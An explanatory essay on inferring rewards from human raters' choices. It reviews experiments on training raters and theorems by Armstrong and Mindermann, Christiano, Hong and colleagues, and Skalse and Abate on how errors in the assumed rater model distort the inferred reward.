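Apart from the experiment with numbers on the screen, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the main training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

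One objection is that this trains people to fit the mathematical model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. Their experiments can't test this, because the researchers told participants what everything in the game was worth. Someone rating chatbot answers has no such list, and training might change what she values as well as how she reports it.

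The partial-return training also did much more than clarify the question. It told people not to pick a path because it looked likely to lead to a higher score later, and afterwards asked them which path had the highest score so far. People can answer that question by arithmetic, without preferring the path they pick. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), their agreement with the rule they had learned averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned the regret rule.

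A better fit also doesn't guarantee better inferred rewards. After the partial-return training, people's choices matched the intended model far more often, but the rewards inferred from them led to relatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial-return choices can reveal. The inferred rewards improved in most of the other experiments.

Still, raters' answers aren't neutral just because nobody tried to influence them. Raters can read "Which path do you prefer?" in different ways, as they can with "helpful", because it doesn't say whether to count what happens next. A question that specifies this is easier to interpret, and it is hard to object to if raters agree that it asks about something they care about. By that standard, the case for encouraging raters to judge by regret is much stronger than the case for encouraging them to judge by partial return.

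Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking about both results and decisions, and keeping the answers separate. Raters who judge results would say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while raters who judge decisions would say that it is better not to buy a ticket. A developer who knew which question each answer addressed could learn from both.

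## What can be proved when the rater model is wrong

Training may bring raters' choices closer to a formula, but no formula will match them exactly. Several researchers have tried to prove how much this matters, and their conclusions range from hopeful to bleak. The rater from earlier, with β = 1, is a useful test for each result. Answer A is better by 1 because it is more accurate, but the rater values answer B's extra length at 2. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality therefore wrongly infers that B is better by 1.

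### Many explanations for the same choices

The most pessimistic result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Like Shah and colleagues, they divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and the planner that turns it into actions. They give the observer a large advantage by assuming it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

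Suppose the observer knows that a rater always picks the longer answer. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | She takes length as a sign of accuracy |
| Long answers | She picks what she wants |
| Short answers | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit |

All four predict the same choice for every pair of answers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce the behaviour whatever the reward is, as in the last row.

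This ambiguity is worse than those described earlier. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, and observing a person in new surroundings can resolve some of the others. That doesn't help here, because each planner specifies differently what the person would do there.

A robot cannot rule out large losses by acting cautiously either. Suppose it has to serve one of two drinks, and knows that one is worth 1 and the other −1 but not which is which. If it always serves the first, it may lose 2 compared with the better choice. If it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever drink is better. In general, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could lose.

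### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation.

Running the planner on the reward reproduces the rater's behaviour, so no explanation of that behaviour can be much shorter than a bare description of it. Adding one short instruction to the description, that she wants exactly what she does, produces a complete explanation. The second row of the table is therefore almost as short as any explanation can be, and so are the third and fourth.

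The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. The paper gives the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need thousands of such details. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit, so one that needs 20 extra bits starts out about a million times less probable.

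The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. The paper supports it with evidence that people disagree about what is irrational and that nobody has found a simple rule for deciding. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation could be only slightly shorter than the others. Simplicity also can't separate an explanation from its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues the opposite of what she wants, because reversing both parts takes one short instruction. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone who already knew the right explanation could design a language that expresses it in a single character.

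The choice of explanation matters because a developer keeps only the reward and trains a system to pursue it. Training on the rewards in the second and third rows of the table would produce systems with opposite goals.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games, describes a similar difficulty in an essay on the Alignment Forum. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls the problem easy only because of these assumptions, and he considers it wide open.

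His explanation starts from the aim of building systems that make better decisions than human experts. A perfectly accurate model of an expert would only copy her, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of her mistakes so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to drop. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". But developers can't train it by rewarding accurate predictions, as they usually would, because a model can predict her decisions accurately without separating the good ones from the bad.

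Christiano accepts that simple error models can work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He doubts that these models would work for designing a city or running a company.

One reply is that modest assumptions about people may be enough to infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope so, since noisy rationality assumes too much, a preference for simple explanations assumes too little, and many possible assumptions lie between the two. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

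Some normative assumptions seem safe. If we assume that people get what they want more often than not, we can reject the hypothesis that a rater wants short answers but always picks long ones. But we still can't tell whether a rater who picks long answers wants length or mistakes it for accuracy. We could ask her and treat her considered answer as correct, but the paper warns that such answers can also change. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. I would trust a rater's explanation more than a guess, but trusting it is itself a normative assumption.

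### When a small mistake does large damage

Noisy rationality is also a strong normative assumption. It fixes the planner, so comparisons can determine the reward up to a constant once β is known. The impossibility argument then no longer applies, and the main question becomes how much error a slightly wrong planner can cause in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

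$$D = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

where $p(c)$ is how often the person really picks option $c$ and $q(c)$ is how often the assumed model says she would, given her true reward. It is 0 when the two agree. Our rater picks A 27 percent of the time when her reward for accuracy predicts 73 percent, so $D$ is 0.46. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of its parameters.

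Their first result is negative, and a simplified version of their example shows why. A person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and an unknown number θ represents which end she prefers. The only recorded choice is 1, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 overvalue a tiny region at the top of the dial, which makes each setting there a billion times more likely than noisy rationality predicts. If the region covers a trillionth of the dial, they choose from it less than one time in a thousand, so their behaviour as a whole is almost exactly noisily rational. Yet the recorded choice is far more probable for them than for someone who prefers the top, so an observer who knew they overvalued this region would infer that θ is close to 0.

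Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any dataset, provided that actions vary continuously. The squared reward error can exceed half of its largest possible value no matter how small the model error is. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The data are also less typical than they seem. The proof requires each recorded action to be the person's single most likely one, but when actions vary continuously, even the most likely action can lie in a range she rarely uses.

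The theorem doesn't cover our rater, who picks one of two answers instead of a point on a dial. A milder version of the problem remains when choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose the true gap is 9.2, so that noisy rationality predicts the rater will pick the better answer 99.99 percent of the time, but occasional slips reduce the actual rate to 99.9 percent. The model error is only 0.0014, yet the inferred gap drops to 6.9.

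### When better models guarantee better rewards

The second result of Hong and colleagues is positive, under a condition called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount $c$. The expected reward error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{average model error}$$

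where the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters. Since the reward error is a squared distance, halving the distance that the bound allows requires a model error four times smaller.

For a choice between two answers at β = 1, the bend is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when the rater is undecided but only about 0.0001 when she picks one answer 99.99 percent of the time. The bound is therefore useful only if gaps are moderate. The table shows the bound for our rater with different tastes for length, assuming that the true and inferred gaps in accuracy lie between −1 and 1. The condition must hold for both the assumed model and the rater's real choices, so $c$ also depends on her taste.

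| Value of the extra length | Model error | Squared reward error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 4 | 20 |

A slight preference for length causes only a small error, as the theorem guarantees. In the last row the theorem still holds, but its bound isn't useful because the squared error can't exceed 4 in this range anyway.

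A developer also can't calculate the model error, because that requires knowing the true reward. Held-out comparisons from this rater wouldn't reveal a problem in any row.

The condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose going up leads to a choice between two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and the alternative is worth 6. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up therefore reveals that θ is either low or high, but not which, so the curve has two peaks. Hong and colleagues present a grid with this structure and warn that relying on the bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

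They also derive limits on the model error for particular biases, such as short-sightedness. These limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they can be very loose. For example, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount of 0.98, the limit for a person whose true discount is 0.97 is 500, compared with 0.46 for our rater's strong taste for length.

### Simulated and human demonstrations

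The experiments suggest that errors are usually much smaller than the worst case. Hong and colleagues used three grids to simulate people who could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer spot worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In both cases, a small model error led to a small reward error, which grew less than proportionally with the model error.

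The same held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect play, and as they mixed in more of the imitation program, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

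This evidence is encouraging but limited. The mixture moves straight towards the right answer, whereas a researcher improving a model of people has to guess which changes will bring it closer. The observer also had only one unknown number to infer in each experiment. It could place the landing pad too far to the left or right, but it couldn't infer that crashing was the goal.

### What noisy rationality tolerates

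Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes in the model are harmless. They call a model robust to a kind of behaviour if, given unlimited data on that behaviour, an observer using the model always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if the same behaviour is best under both, and in a strong sense if all possible behaviours have the same ranking under both.

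Noisy rationality is robust, in the weak sense, to exactly those people who take every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the shape of their errors. The assumption that people never err is not robust to any departure from it, because an observer who makes it has to treat every action a person ever takes as one of the best. If a rater picks the worse of two poems even once, the observer has to conclude that the two are equally good. This is a formal reason to prefer noisy rationality even if its exponential formula is wrong.

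Noisy rationality is robust in the strong sense only to a wrong β. Suppose three poems are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a rater with β = 1 answers at random 10 percent of the time. She picks them 63, 25 and 11 percent of the time. Fitting the formula to these choices still ranks the poems correctly, but places the middle poem 47 percent of the way from worst to best instead of halfway. A system that produced the best poem 48 percent of the time and the worst otherwise would then seem better than one that always produced the middle poem, although it is slightly worse.

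Our rater fails even the weak test, because she picks the more accurate answer only 27 percent of the time. If she valued the length at 0.5, she would pick the more accurate answer 62 percent of the time and pass the test for this pair. But the theorem requires the best option to win whatever the true reward is, and a taste for length worth 0.5 would outweigh an accuracy gap of 0.2. The rater whose changing mood favours neither poem on average passes, since the better poem still wins more often.

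Skalse and Abate also find that noisy rationality is not robust to a wrong discount on later rewards or a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. They expect a nearly correct discount to give a nearly correct reward, but leave this for later work.

### When nearly right is not enough

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that this expectation can fail badly. They replace equivalence with STARC distance. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward that never affect behaviour, rescale what is left to the same size, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. A model is robust up to ε if the inferred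 reward is always within ε of the true one.

With this measure, noisy rationality is robust to a person exactly when she behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of hers. This condition is easy to apply to an omitted factor, because our rater behaves like a noisily rational person who values accuracy plus length. The model is robust to her only if adding length hardly changes the ranking, whatever reward she might have. A fixed taste for length fails this condition because it can reverse any accuracy gap smaller than itself.

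Another theorem covers people whose behaviour differs only very slightly from the formula. A noisily rational rater picks A 50.25 percent of the time if A is better by 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time if B is better by 0.01, so a deviation of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. According to the theorem, no model in which choice probabilities change continuously with reward can guarantee a distance below 1 against all small deviations.

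Ruling out such tiny rewards as unlikely doesn't help, because a reward can meet a minimum size and still consist mostly of parts that cancel out, like the points that a robot gains on entering a room and loses on leaving.

Cancelling rewards also explain the result about discounts. Suppose a person can walk to a shop directly or by way of a café, and her reward may or may not include 900 points for reaching the café and a loss of 1,000 on the next step. If she values a reward one step later at 90 percent of its immediate value, these cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether they are there. At 91 percent they leave a loss of 10, which could decide whether the café is worth visiting. An observer who wrongly assumes 91 percent therefore can't be sure of inferring a reward close to the true one. The problem remains when the mistake in the discount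 is smaller, because larger cancelling rewards can leave the same loss. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two discounts differ at all, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to lie within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

Wrong beliefs about outcomes have the same effect. On a slippery grid, a step to the right might go straight or along either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 3 for going straight and 0 for each diagonal averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so the person behaves the same way under both. If the observer thinks every step goes straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalizes it.

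Both results matter for demonstrations and for raters who judge by what they expect to happen next. They do not affect a rater who judges single answers with no later consequences.

### Why the results differ

These theorems don't contradict one another, because they count errors differently.

| Work | What counts as an error in the reward | When the guarantee must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, linear bound | Squared distance between parameters | On average over datasets, for the true reward |
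| Skalse and Abate, first paper | Any change in the best behaviour, or in the ranking | For every reward considered |
| Skalse and Abate, second paper | STARC distance between rankings | For every reward considered |

Suppose A is more accurate by only 0.01 and our rater values B's extra length at 0.02. The analyst infers that B is better by 0.01. The squared reward error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1, the worst possible. Skalse and Abate criticize squared distance for this reason, and because it can be large when two rewards differ only in scale.

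The choice between STARC distance and squared distance depends on the stakes. A language model trained hard enough on the inferred reward will nearly always give the worse answer, but each worse answer loses only 0.01 in reward. This counts as a total failure under STARC distance, which compares the loss with the largest possible loss in that choice. That comparison makes sense when the unit of reward is unknown, as it is if nobody has measured β. If the developer knows the unit and other choices matter far more, squared distance gives a better idea of the harm.

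The remaining difference is which rewards the observer considers. The cancelling rewards at the café can't mislead an observer who only has to infer the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, which helps explain why the experiments went so well. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some rewards in advance could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is not ruled out.

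A developer could try this with our rater by using a reward model that can respond to accuracy but not to length. If length and accuracy varied independently across the answers, her taste for length would act like noise, and the accurate answer would get the higher reward. But if she wants long answers for the detail they contain, the developer has left part of what she values out of the model.
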